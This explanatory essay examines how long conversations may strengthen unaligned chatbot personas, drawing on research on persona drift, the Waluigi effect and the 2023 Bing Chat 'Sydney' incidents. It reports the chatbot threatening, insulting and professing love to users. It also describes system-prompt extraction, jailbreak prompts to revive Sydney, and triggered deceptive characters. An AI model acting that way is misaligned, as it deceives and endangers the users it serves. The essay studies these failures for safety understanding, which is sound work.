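# How long conversations can strengthen unaligned AI personas

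## What a chatbot persona is and how conversation shapes it

A chatbot's persona is the character its replies express: its manner, its claims about itself, its stated values and its apparent aims. Companies that build chatbots on large language models train them to act as a helpful and harmless assistant by default. This persona usually lasts for a whole conversation, but not always. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users with blackmail and professed love for them in February 2023. As a conversation goes on, the same underlying mechanism sometimes makes an unintended character like this more committed and sometimes brings the assistant back.

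### Predicting text in many voices

A large language model estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan and colleagues write the model as a probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens so far. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. All the text the model reads before it writes is its context.

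Models acquire this ability in pre-training, when developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast body of human writing well. That writing includes politicians' speeches and quarrels on web forums, and to continue them a model needs some grasp of how the speakers talk and what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pre-trained model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. A model can only continue such a story sensibly if it keeps track of what each character knows and wants.

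Nothing in pre-training marks one of these voices as the model's own. The context determines which voice the model uses, partly through in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as the ability to "carry on in the same vein" and treat it as the root of role-play in chatbots. Tone is also a pattern, so a page of sarcastic answers gives the model examples of how this speaker answers.

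### How developers favour one character

The crudest way to make a pre-trained model act as an assistant is to write an assistant into its context. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 project that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued in the same pattern.

Developers use post-training to give a model its assistant persona. They train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, argue that this mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. In models that had only been through pre-training, the researchers found that the assistant persona's counterpart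 resembled helpful human professionals such as consultants and coaches.

Post-training makes a model likely to act as the assistant, but Lu and colleagues conclude that it "only loosely tethers" the model to that persona. They put harmful questions to three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Without an assigned character, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When the context first assigned them a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. These models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to those systems. But each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the added context caused the increase.

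Operators deliberately use this sensitivity by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally don't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with one, to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Operators can also use the system prompt to give the chatbot a name and a personality.

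A software fault showed how much a persona can depend on that prompt. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's persona instructions to the model only on the first turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). On later turns, the model received the conversation without the instructions. In a reconstruction, Fraile Navarro sent the instructions on every turn in 20 sessions and saw no failures. When the instructions were missing after the first turn and the history contained between one and fifteen automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions failed. In 31 of those, the agent treated Paul as somebody else. Restoring the instructions restored the persona in 10 out of 10 sessions.

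Conversation by itself could also sustain the Paul persona, at least for a while. When the first turn was a conversation with a human that was rich in Paul's personality, the agent stayed Paul in all 20 sessions, even after the instructions were gone.

### What the model reads before each reply

Conversation can shape a chatbot's persona because the model processes the whole conversation again for each reply. In a hypothetical example, a library uses a system prompt to instruct its chatbot to give friendly, accurate help. In the first turn, a user asks about Sunday opening hours, and the chatbot gives them. In the second, the user complains that the door was locked last Sunday, and the chatbot answers sharply that the user must have misread the clock. In the third, the user asks how to renew a book.

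Before writing its third reply, the model reads the system prompt, the three user messages and its own two earlier replies. The sharp answer is now part of the input, like all the other text. A courteous third reply would fit the system prompt and the post-training, but a curt one would fit the most recent example of how the chatbot talks. If the library's software deleted the sharp answer before sending the text, the model would have no record of it.

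The companies' technical documentation describes the same arrangement. OpenAI calls each request to its models "independent and stateless", and even when its service stores the conversation for the developer, all the earlier text still counts as input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time, and adds that they can write the assistant's side of it themselves instead of using Claude's replies.

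Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that its newer models keep this reasoning in the context for later turns, while some older ones drop it. The context also has a maximum size, up to a million tokens on some Claude models. When a session approaches the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). These features change which text the model reads, but they don't give it a separate memory.

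Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. (A model with private reasoning could write down an object and stick to it, but then the object would be in the context.) Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of characters compatible with the text so far, and each new exchange narrows that range.

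A formula from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, puts all this compactly. The reply at turn t is

rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where p is the system prompt, hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier messages and replies, uₜ is the user's newest message, and f is the model, whose weights stay fixed throughout. If a persona changes in the middle of a conversation, the cause has to lie in h or u, or in how much p still counts beside them.

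### When a persona is unaligned

An unaligned persona is a character whose expressed aims or conduct conflict with what the developer intended, as when a chatbot threatens or deceives its user. A character can be far from the default assistant without being unaligned. For example, a pirate who gives correct cooking advice at the user's request does no harm. Lu and colleagues found that assigning one model the role of *angel* or *demon* moved it about equally far from its assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

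The definition leaves out what, if anything, lies behind the words, partly because expressed aims are poor evidence of hidden ones. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence that implied a secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. They thought it extremely implausible that training had instilled this goal. Runaway paperclip production is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model was most likely repeating that familiar story.

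Researchers also disagree about whether there is anything behind the character. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no "true authentic voice" for a misbehaving chatbot to reveal. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is an alien agent wearing the assistant as a mask, which people in the field call a "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. They lean away from the strong shoggoth view but leave the question open. A definition based on conduct works under any of these views, because the person reading a chatbot's threat faces the same threat in each case.

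### Drifting in, staying, deepening, resisting

A model can drift into a character, stay in it, become more extreme in it, or become harder to return to its usual behavior. These changes can happen separately, but reports of chatbots "going off the rails" tend to treat them as one.

Even "persona drift", the usual term for the first of these, has two uses. Lu and colleagues use it for a model's movement away from the assistant persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it to mean losing an assigned role, which often means moving back towards the default persona. The neutral sense is a measurable move away from whatever persona the model started with.

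A persona can persist through a conversation without continuing to strengthen. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied how far small open-weight models presented themselves as a user's only source of support. One set of conversations established a clingy stance and another a stance with clear boundaries. Chen then removed the instructions that had set up each stance and continued both sets with identical neutral messages. To measure the stance without affecting the conversation, Chen copied the history, added a fixed neutral question, scored the answer and discarded the copy. The two groups stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, so the stance persisted, but it stopped growing after roughly six turns.

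Resistance to correction has to be measured separately. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user push a wrong answer over several turns and then ask the model to disregard the pressure. Shnaidman measured resistance as the probability that the model still gives the wrong answer after that request, minus the probability that it gives the same answer in a clean context. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 0.659 on a set of hard questions. The experiment tested factual answers, but the same subtraction would work for a persona.

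Entrenchment means that a persona becomes stronger, in the sense of more extreme, or harder to dislodge as the conversation grows. Drift alone doesn't count as entrenchment, because it describes only how the persona arose. A persona that is as strong at turn 50 as it was at turn 6 has persisted but not entrenched. Erosion is the opposite of entrenchment and means that a persona fades as the conversation grows.

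| What happens | What to measure | Sign of entrenchment | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting into the character | How often it appears in the first place | None | None |
| Staying in it | How often it still appears on later, neutral turns | None, if the rate only holds steady | The rate falls |
| Becoming more extreme | Ratings of hostility or deception on the same question, asked at different points | Ratings rise | Ratings fall towards the assistant's |
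| Becoming harder to bring back | How well the same correction works early and late | It works less well later | It works better later, or becomes unnecessary |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models characters such as the vampire Lestat and the fictional computer HAL 9000, and found that the personas weakened over conversations of more than 100 turns. The characters' personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no persona assigned. The models also refused harmful requests more often, moving towards their usual rate.

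### Three explanations

In the accumulated-evidence explanation, the history, h, matters most. Each reply in a given character adds evidence about who is speaking, so a hostile or deceptive character should become more probable the longer it talks. This explanation builds on Shanahan and colleagues' description of conversation as extending or overwriting the character that the opening prompt sets up.

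On the wearing-away explanation, the pull of the system prompt (p) weakens during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* summarises 2024 work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the prompt has less influence as other text accumulates. If this explanation is right, an assigned character should fade towards the model's trained default, even when that character is unaligned.

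Lu and colleagues provide evidence for the latest-message explanation. They measured how close a model is to its assistant persona along a direction in its internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. The model's position on this axis depended mostly on the newest user message and much less on its position a turn earlier. If so, a persona that seems to deepen is mainly a response to a user who keeps encouraging it, and changing the subject should be enough to bring the assistant persona back.

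## Sydney: Bing Chat in February 2023

All three explanations have to fit the case of Bing Chat, which first drew wide attention to unaligned personas. Some of its long conversations in February 2023 got worse as they went on, but in at least one conversation the chatbot seems to have threatened the user in its first reply.

### Before and after the launch

The Sydney character appeared before Bing Chat's public launch. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the developer Simon Willison, cites a complaint about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney" that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the user said they wanted to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) reported the complaint three months later, and by then many more people had seen similar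 replies.

Microsoft had tested chatbots under the codename Sydney in India since late 2020, and in the winter of 2022 began testing one built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, later wrote that the trials had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", although at least one such complaint was on Microsoft's own website. People familiar with the two companies' dealings said that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers.

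Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February. Within two days, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, and Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had each got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. In the text, which Willison (2023) reproduces in *Bing*, Microsoft gave the chatbot the codename Sydney, told it to keep that name secret, called its rules "confidential and permanent" and asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Microsoft confirmed that the leaked rules and codename were real, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Parakhin hinted that the real prompt also contained sample dialogues, so the leaked version is probably incomplete.

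Bing Chat's prompt used the name Sydney for the helpful search assistant. Journalists and users soon used it for the hostile or lovesick character, but a chatbot that called itself Sydney wasn't necessarily showing an unaligned persona.

### Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation

The most famous conversation was Kevin Roose's, on the evening of 14 February. Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that it lasted about two hours and came to about 10,000 words. He had seen screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits and wanted to try it himself. Mollman (2023) notes that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone.

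The *Times* published the transcript two days later. At first the chatbot gave information, as a search assistant should. Its darker character appeared when Roose asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the parts of ourselves that we suppress. Fox News reports that the chatbot answered hypothetically, saying that if it had a shadow self, it would feel tired of being confined to chat mode. Roose had more or less specified this character by asking the question, since any full answer had to describe something hidden and unwelcome. The chatbot also expressed wishes to be human, hack computers, steal nuclear codes and engineer a deadly pandemic.

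The chatbot then introduced itself as Sydney and declared that it loved Roose. This declaration is harder to trace to anything he had asked for, and Roose's interviewer at The Ringer called the romance unilateral. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes Roose as writing that the chatbot fixated on love for much of the next hour, which would put the declaration roughly halfway through the conversation.

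The chatbot first described its dark wishes as those of a self it might not have, but it later stated its love for Roose as a fact. It also moved from claims about itself to claims about him. Fortune (2023) reported that when Roose said he was happily married, the chatbot insisted that he wasn't and told him that his spouse didn't love him.

Roose wrote that the chatbot kept returning to its love for him however hard he tried to deflect or change the subject, and that it went from flirtatious to obsessive. This is hard to reconcile with the latest-message explanation, under which a new subject should have brought back the search assistant. Some of his deflections were weak tests of that explanation. A reply that he was happily married, for example, is still a message about love and marriage, so another reply about love is unsurprising. Questions on unrelated subjects are much better tests,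 and by Roose's account the persona persisted through those too. If his account is accurate, the persona became both more extreme and hard to dislodge, which are the two signs of entrenchment.

### Hostility in shorter conversations

Other users met hostile or distressed characters much sooner than Roose did. The table compares his conversation with five others from the same month. The last column matters because Bing could search the web and bring what people had written about it into its context.

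| Conversation | Length | Had the chatbot read about itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin von Hagen, threat | Almost certainly one turn | Yes, it ran two web searches first |
| Reddit user, lost memories | Five turns, with distress from the third | No sign of it |
| Reddit user, dispute about the date | At least 12 turns, with open irritation by the eighth | No sign of it |
| Associated Press, insults | Long, but defensive after a handful of questions | Probably, since it complained of past news coverage |
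| Seth Lazar, threat | Not reported | It had information about Roose's story, from a search or from Lazar |
| Kevin Roose, declarations of love | About two hours | Not reported |

Von Hagen's case is the clearest evidence that the chatbot could turn hostile without a long conversation. Five days after posting the leaked rules on Twitter, he asked it for its honest opinion of him. In the version that Willison reproduces, he also asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", then wrote a reply that mentioned his tweet, called him a potential threat and ranked its rules above not harming him. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that Microsoft's rules allowed only at the start of a conversation. So this was almost certainly the first turn, with no earlier replies to build on and no time for the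 system prompt's influence to weaken. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* quotes a differently worded reply with much the same accusation, which suggests that von Hagen got this result more than once.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot told him "I can hack you, I can expose you, I can ruin you" and then deleted its messages. His post of 16 February, which My Modern Met reproduces, describes the threat as punishment for exposing the chatbot's plans to Roose. The *Times* had only published the transcript that day, and according to the leaked prompt the model's internal knowledge ended in 2021, so the information about Roose must have come from a web search or from Lazar's messages. Without a turn count, the case doesn't show whether the conversation's length mattered.

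The chatbot's hostility escalated during a long exchange with Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the chatbot first complained to him about news coverage of its errors, then insulted his looks, and finally compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It became more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. But the agency also found that only a handful of questions about past mistakes made the chatbot defensive, so the length of the conversation here has more to do with how far the hostility went than with whether it began.

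The agency later asked the chatbot to comment on its behaviour. It replied that it didn't recall comparing anyone to Hitler and apologised for any misunderstanding. Whatever sustained the hostile character evidently didn't carry over into that conversation.

The dispute about the date is less famous but more useful, because Willison reproduces much of it turn by turn. A Reddit user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the film wasn't out yet because the year was still 2022. It corrected the user politely at first, but by their eighth message it was complaining that they were wasting its time, and in reply to the tenth it said they had "not been a good user". When the user protested that they had meant well, it accused them of trying to deceive it. They then asked how they could help it believe them, and it demanded that they apologise, drop the argument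 or start again with a better attitude.

The user stayed polite and became more conciliatory towards the end, while the chatbot became more hostile. Its later replies repeat phrases from earlier ones, including the claim that it had been "right, clear, and polite". This looks like a model continuing a pattern in its own text, and of all the Sydney conversations, this one probably best supports the accumulated-evidence explanation.

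The conversation about lost memories also got more extreme with each reply, but the user's messages contributed more to the escalation. The chatbot claimed it could recall an earlier session, and the user pointed out that it had produced nothing. It then wrote that it didn't know how to remember. The user asked how this made it feel, and it replied at length that it was sad and scared. After the user explained that Microsoft had designed it this way, it asked why it had to be Bing Search.

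### Microsoft's explanation

On 15 February, the day before the Roose transcript came out, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the user's tone. Microsoft added that it took a lot of prompting to get such off-tone replies and that most users wouldn't run into them. A spokesperson said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*).

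Parakhin wrote more specifically that in long conversations, a fault in the labelling of messages caused the model to mix up who had said what. It sometimes predicted the user's next line instead of replying, and it tended to continue whatever was going on: "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". This is close to the accumulated-evidence explanation, with a software fault making the problem worse. Parakhin also wrote that when people switched topics, the model could mistakenly continue the previous conversation, which may be what happened in Roose's chat.

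Fifteen questions can't be a threshold for hostility, because Bing became hostile after a single turn with von Hagen and a handful of questions from the Associated Press. At most, it is the point where Microsoft saw the problem become common. The explanation that Bing copied the user's tone doesn't fit the *Avatar* dispute either. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot was defaming people and could suggest that users harm others.

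Microsoft said that long sessions were the problem, and its statement deserves some weight because only Microsoft could see the unpublished conversations. But it didn't publish how often the problem occurred in long and short conversations, and it had an interest in making the problem look rare. Within days, it capped the length of conversations.

### Rival diagnoses

Many people outside Microsoft blamed weak post-training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on a written description of how the chatbot should behave. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad. He also raised the more worrying possibility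 that such failures are harder to remove from larger, more capable models.

Weak post-training could also explain why conversations got worse as they went on. A model trained only to imitate good sample conversations gets little practice at recovering from bad ones. One odd reply makes the context less like the samples, so the next reply is more likely to be odd too, and the errors accumulate. A model that has trained on ratings of its own replies is more likely to learn to return to an even tone.

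Some circumstantial evidence supports this diagnosis. ChatGPT had been public since November, and Willison noted that it had produced nothing like Bing's range of strange replies. But Bing also had a different underlying model, a different system prompt and access to the web, which could explain the difference. On 1 March Parakhin wrote that a new version of Bing used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that the original had received little or no training of this kind.

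Others looked to the system prompt. Willison wondered, half-jokingly, whether the request for entertaining and engaging replies explained everything. TechRadar put the threat to von Hagen down to a clash with the rules, such as the one about keeping the codename secret. This fits the text of the threat well. The chatbot told von Hagen that its rules were "confidential and permanent", which is the prompt's own wording, and it went on to recite several of its safety rules almost as Microsoft had written them. Far from having faded, the prompt supplied much of the content of the threat. (Some writers later went further and used Sydney to illustrate the Waluigi effect, a conjecture that training a model to be one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out.)

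Willison also suggested that in longer conversations the rules might have scrolled out of the text the model could read. This is an extreme form of the wearing-away explanation. It could apply to Roose's 10,000-word conversation, but it can't explain a threat in the first turn.

Users posted the chatbot's strangest replies, and journalists wrote about them. If a later user asked about Sydney, a web search could add those stories to the model's context before it answered. When a writer at Tom's Hardware asked who had harmed it, the chatbot named Liu and von Hagen. To a language model, an article about a vengeful chatbot describes the character it is supposed to play. Such articles probably made the threats more specific and more likely, but they can't have created the character, because the November 2022 complaint came before any of the coverage.

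Mollman quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that the further a user teases the system "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Roose and von Hagen had both asked questions that invited a dark answer, and Parakhin complained of users who kept up rude or strange messages for several turns to confuse the model. The *Avatar* user, however, only corrected the model about the year.

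Several of these diagnoses can be right, because they mostly explain different things. Weak post-training would explain why Bing was so much easier to upset than ChatGPT. The system prompt, the search results and the users' questions help to explain which character appeared and when. Only the argument about accumulating errors does much to explain why Bing got worse over a conversation.

### What published transcripts can prove

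Willison judged that the early screenshots of Bing Chat were probably not fakes, because they fitted so well with one another and with what reliable writers had found. A Reddit user reported that Bing Chat had reacted with hostility to an Ars Technica article about its leaked prompt, and Ars Technica independently confirmed the behaviour.

The published transcripts can't show how often Bing gave strange replies, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones. In the same week, Microsoft reported that 71% of user ratings of Bing's answers were positive. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that reusing other people's prompts never seemed to work, though he eventually got a result by following up von Hagen's tweet. A model's output is partly random and Microsoft kept changing the system, so failing to reproduce a reply doesn't discredit the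 original, but it does suggest that the same prompts didn't reliably produce such replies.

The published record may also leave out some of the worst replies. According to Tom's Hardware, the software sometimes erased a provocative answer before it finished appearing, and the threat against Lazar survived only because he was recording his screen.

It is especially hard to tell from these cases how much long conversations contribute to a chatbot's strange behavior. They may cause it, but people also keep talking to a chatbot because it is behaving strangely. Someone who asks Bing for a recipe leaves after two turns, while a columnist will probably stay for another hour after Bing declares its love. Even if 15-question sessions went wrong far more often than short ones, this could explain part of the difference. Separating the two effects would require putting the same question to the same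 model with and without the earlier conversation, and nobody published such a test on Bing Chat.

### Later reappearances

Microsoft's restrictions made the character harder to reach but didn't remove it. Some users brought it back with special prompts or by having the chatbot read web pages, including a site called Bring Sydney Back. In February 2024, users shared prompts that led the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten people and encourage suicide. Many of them thought Sydney had returned. Microsoft said the prompts were deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters and that people using the service normally wouldn't see such replies.

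The character may have come back because the same weights were still in use. Users could reach the original underlying model through Copilot's Creative mode until August 2024.

This can't explain the behaviour of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with no connection to Bing. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that its base version, which had no post-training, could write a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice. The model had most likely learned the character from the transcripts and news stories of 2023. If a longer context does provide more evidence about who is speaking, models trained since then should need less context to recognise Sydney.

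## The view that context accumulates as evidence for a character

A reader who opens a novel in the middle can guess from a few lines of dialogue whether a speaker is kind or cruel, and grows more confident with each further line. According to the accumulated-evidence explanation, a language model does much the same with a conversation, but it also writes one speaker's lines, so one cruel reply makes another more likely. This is the strongest argument for expecting unaligned personas to become entrenched.

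### Simulators and their characters

Writers on AI began describing language models as simulators in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues adopted the word. The simulator is the model plus the software that draws tokens from it. The characters it produces are called simulacra, and they can seem to have aims and opinions that the simulator lacks. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who works out the part while playing it.

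The model uses patterns from its training data to fill in much of what the developer's opening prompt leaves out. Novels and film scripts are full of stock plots, and once a conversation resembles one of them, the model has a pattern to continue. Two of the examples that Shanahan and colleagues give closely match Bing Chat: the love triangle, which calls for a rejected lover, and the science-fiction AI that attacks people to protect itself. Kevin Roose introduced the third person in the love triangle when he told Bing that he was happily married.

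Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular message. They use the question mainly to explain a surprising training result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without being asked, and the models went on to express wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. They reason that somebody who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code no longer had this effect, because writing it was then just following instructions.

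This is only indirect evidence about long conversations, because they don't change a model's weights as training does. But Marks and colleagues also cite work on directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all shift a model's activations along these directions, which suggests that a conversation can temporarily cause the same kind of shift that training makes permanent.

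### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) extended the simulator account. Nardo calls the well-behaved character that developers want a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after a hero of Nintendo's Mario games and his spiteful counterpart. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite, and that once a chatbot switches to the waluigi, it stays that way.

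Nardo's running example is Bob, a chatbot whose prompt has him declare that he hates croissants. This would make a croissant-loving Bob easier to elicit, partly because rules tend to appear in text near behaviour that breaks them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants is probably a forum where people discuss them. Likewise, a man who makes speeches against croissants sounds like a character in a story about a breakfast dictatorship, and he may well turn out to be a rebel.

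Nardo also argues from the amount of information it takes to describe a character. If a character is a list of traits with a number for each, such as polite +0.8 and deceitful −0.2, most of the information goes into picking out the traits, and reversing the signs takes very little more. A model with a detailed description of an honest, polite assistant therefore has most of the information it needs to portray a dishonest, rude one. Fiction adds to this by pairing heroes with their opposites, so a reader who meets the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* could guess that a villain like Cruella de Vil will appear.

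These arguments make it plausible that the opposite character is easy to describe, but they don't show that the model will adopt it. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a critique from September 2023, argues that training for a desirable property won't make its opposite easier to elicit if the property is simple and the training data already contains both. Politeness seems to be such a property. A model trained on millions of forum quarrels can already write rude replies, so post-training on polite ones teaches it little about rudeness and makes rude replies less probable.

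Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derived a version of the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a combination of components, each of which is a probability distribution over possible outputs:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is an output, and the weights β add up to one. One component is Luigi. Suppose Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall outputs stay within a small distance ε of the original outputs. If the increase is large enough compared with ε, and the components that agree with Luigi keep their weights, then the weight of a component opposed to Luigi must also rise.

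The theorem's result follows mostly from its assumption about ε. If one component contributes more while the total barely changes, other components must offset the increase. Because the total barely changes, the theorem doesn't predict that the model will behave worse. Lee and colleagues caution that their components needn't correspond to any persona or circuit inside a real model.

### Why the switch might be one-way

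Nardo's second claim matters more for long conversations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At any point, the model's next reply comes from a mixture of characters that fit the text so far. Some of them are well-behaved and others are only pretending to be.
2. A well-behaved character never behaves badly, but a badly behaved one often behaves well.
3. So a good reply fits both sorts of character and rules out neither, while a bad reply rules out the well-behaved ones.
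4. Every reply has some chance of being a bad one.
5. Therefore, the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely it is that the bad character has taken over, and once it has, it stays.

A rude reply can be much stronger evidence about the character than a polite one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the good character is rude once in 1,000 replies and the bad one once in ten. A rude reply then multiplies the odds on the bad character by 100, while a polite reply lowers them by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9). It takes about 44 polite replies to cancel one rude reply, and the bad character has about a 1% chance of getting through 44 replies without being rude again. The claim that the switch is reversible in principle but rarely reverses in practice is weaker than Nardo's and much easier to defend.

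Commenters on Nardo's post soon found a mistake in the step from 4 to 5. A small chance at every reply adds up to near-certainty only if it doesn't keep shrinking, and here it shrinks because each good reply is evidence for Luigi. In one commenter's example, Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds that the character is Luigi, so the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%, however long the conversation goes on.

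Another commenter replied that a model can only read a limited amount of text. If it sees just the last ten outputs, its probability for Waluigi can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B must come eventually. This is correct, but it could take a very long time. After ten As, the chance of a B is about 1 in 2,050 per reply, so a switch would become more likely than not only after about 1,400 more replies. If the model sees twenty outputs, it would take about 1.5 million. Current models can read hundreds of turns at once, so this argument is much weaker than it was in 2023.

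Nardo conceded that the switch isn't inevitable and that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Nardo also suggested that training has already removed the characters that misbehave at random, leaving deceptive ones that behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggers them. Good behaviour is no evidence against such a character. But the phrase determines when the character appears, so a long conversation matters only because it is more likely to contain the phrase.

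Premise 2 is also too strong. Fiction has villains who reform and good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo accepted that such characters remain possible after a bad reply, but guessed that their probability was small and pointed out that a double agent still deceives people. Another commenter thought that good characters who turn bad in stories more often stay bad than turn good again. These are guesses about how common certain plots are, and nobody in the exchange counted any. Marks and colleagues more cautiously raise the related possibility that a model is continuing a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent person becomes corrupted, even though the assistant character has no intention of changing.

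Nardo cited Bing Chat as evidence because in the published examples it turned rude and never turned friendly again. The dispute over the *Avatar* film fits this pattern. But people seldom publish dull conversations, and the same selection would leave out most recoveries. When a reader tried a story in Nardo's style on ChatGPT, the chatbot answered one improper question in character, with a warning that the act was illegal, and then refused the next. Nardo attributed the refusal to the second request, which he said made the story less believable and the model more likely to break character. That may be right, but if the theory can explain both compliance and refusal, neither is much evidence for it.

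### Does post-training change the argument?

The argument so far treats a chatbot as a pure predictor of text, and post-training might change that. Nardo thought that training with human feedback would fail to remove deceptive characters, because they would give the approved answers throughout training. A commenter objected that training can only strengthen a character through what it does during training, so a character that would later turn on its users, but acts just like an honest one during training, gains nothing over the honest one. This objection seems right, but it leaves open whether training would weaken such a character.

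Marks and colleagues found that post-training can make a model a less neutral predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison people. The model completed the message with "heads", the result that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had evidently biased the model's predictions towards the assistant's preferences, even in text outside the assistant's replies. Such a bias could make a hostile character less likely than the conversation alone would make it.

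Marks and colleagues still find the character-based account useful. In their experience, it predicted the behaviour of AI assistants no worse after developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. Context can still accumulate as evidence for a character if the predictor is biased, as long as the bias is limited, because enough evidence can then outweigh it.

### A formula for the accumulation of evidence

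*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) partly answers the question of how much evidence is enough to bring out a behaviour. It proves, within a simplified model, that if a behaviour has any probability at all, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that rises with the length of the prompt. The proof shows only that such prompts exist, so length alone doesn't mean that a conversation about gardening, for example, will trigger the behaviour.

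Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the idea into a form they could test. They start from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The odds that the model is in a given persona equal the odds before any examples, multiplied by how much better that persona explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

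log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples of the persona in the context.
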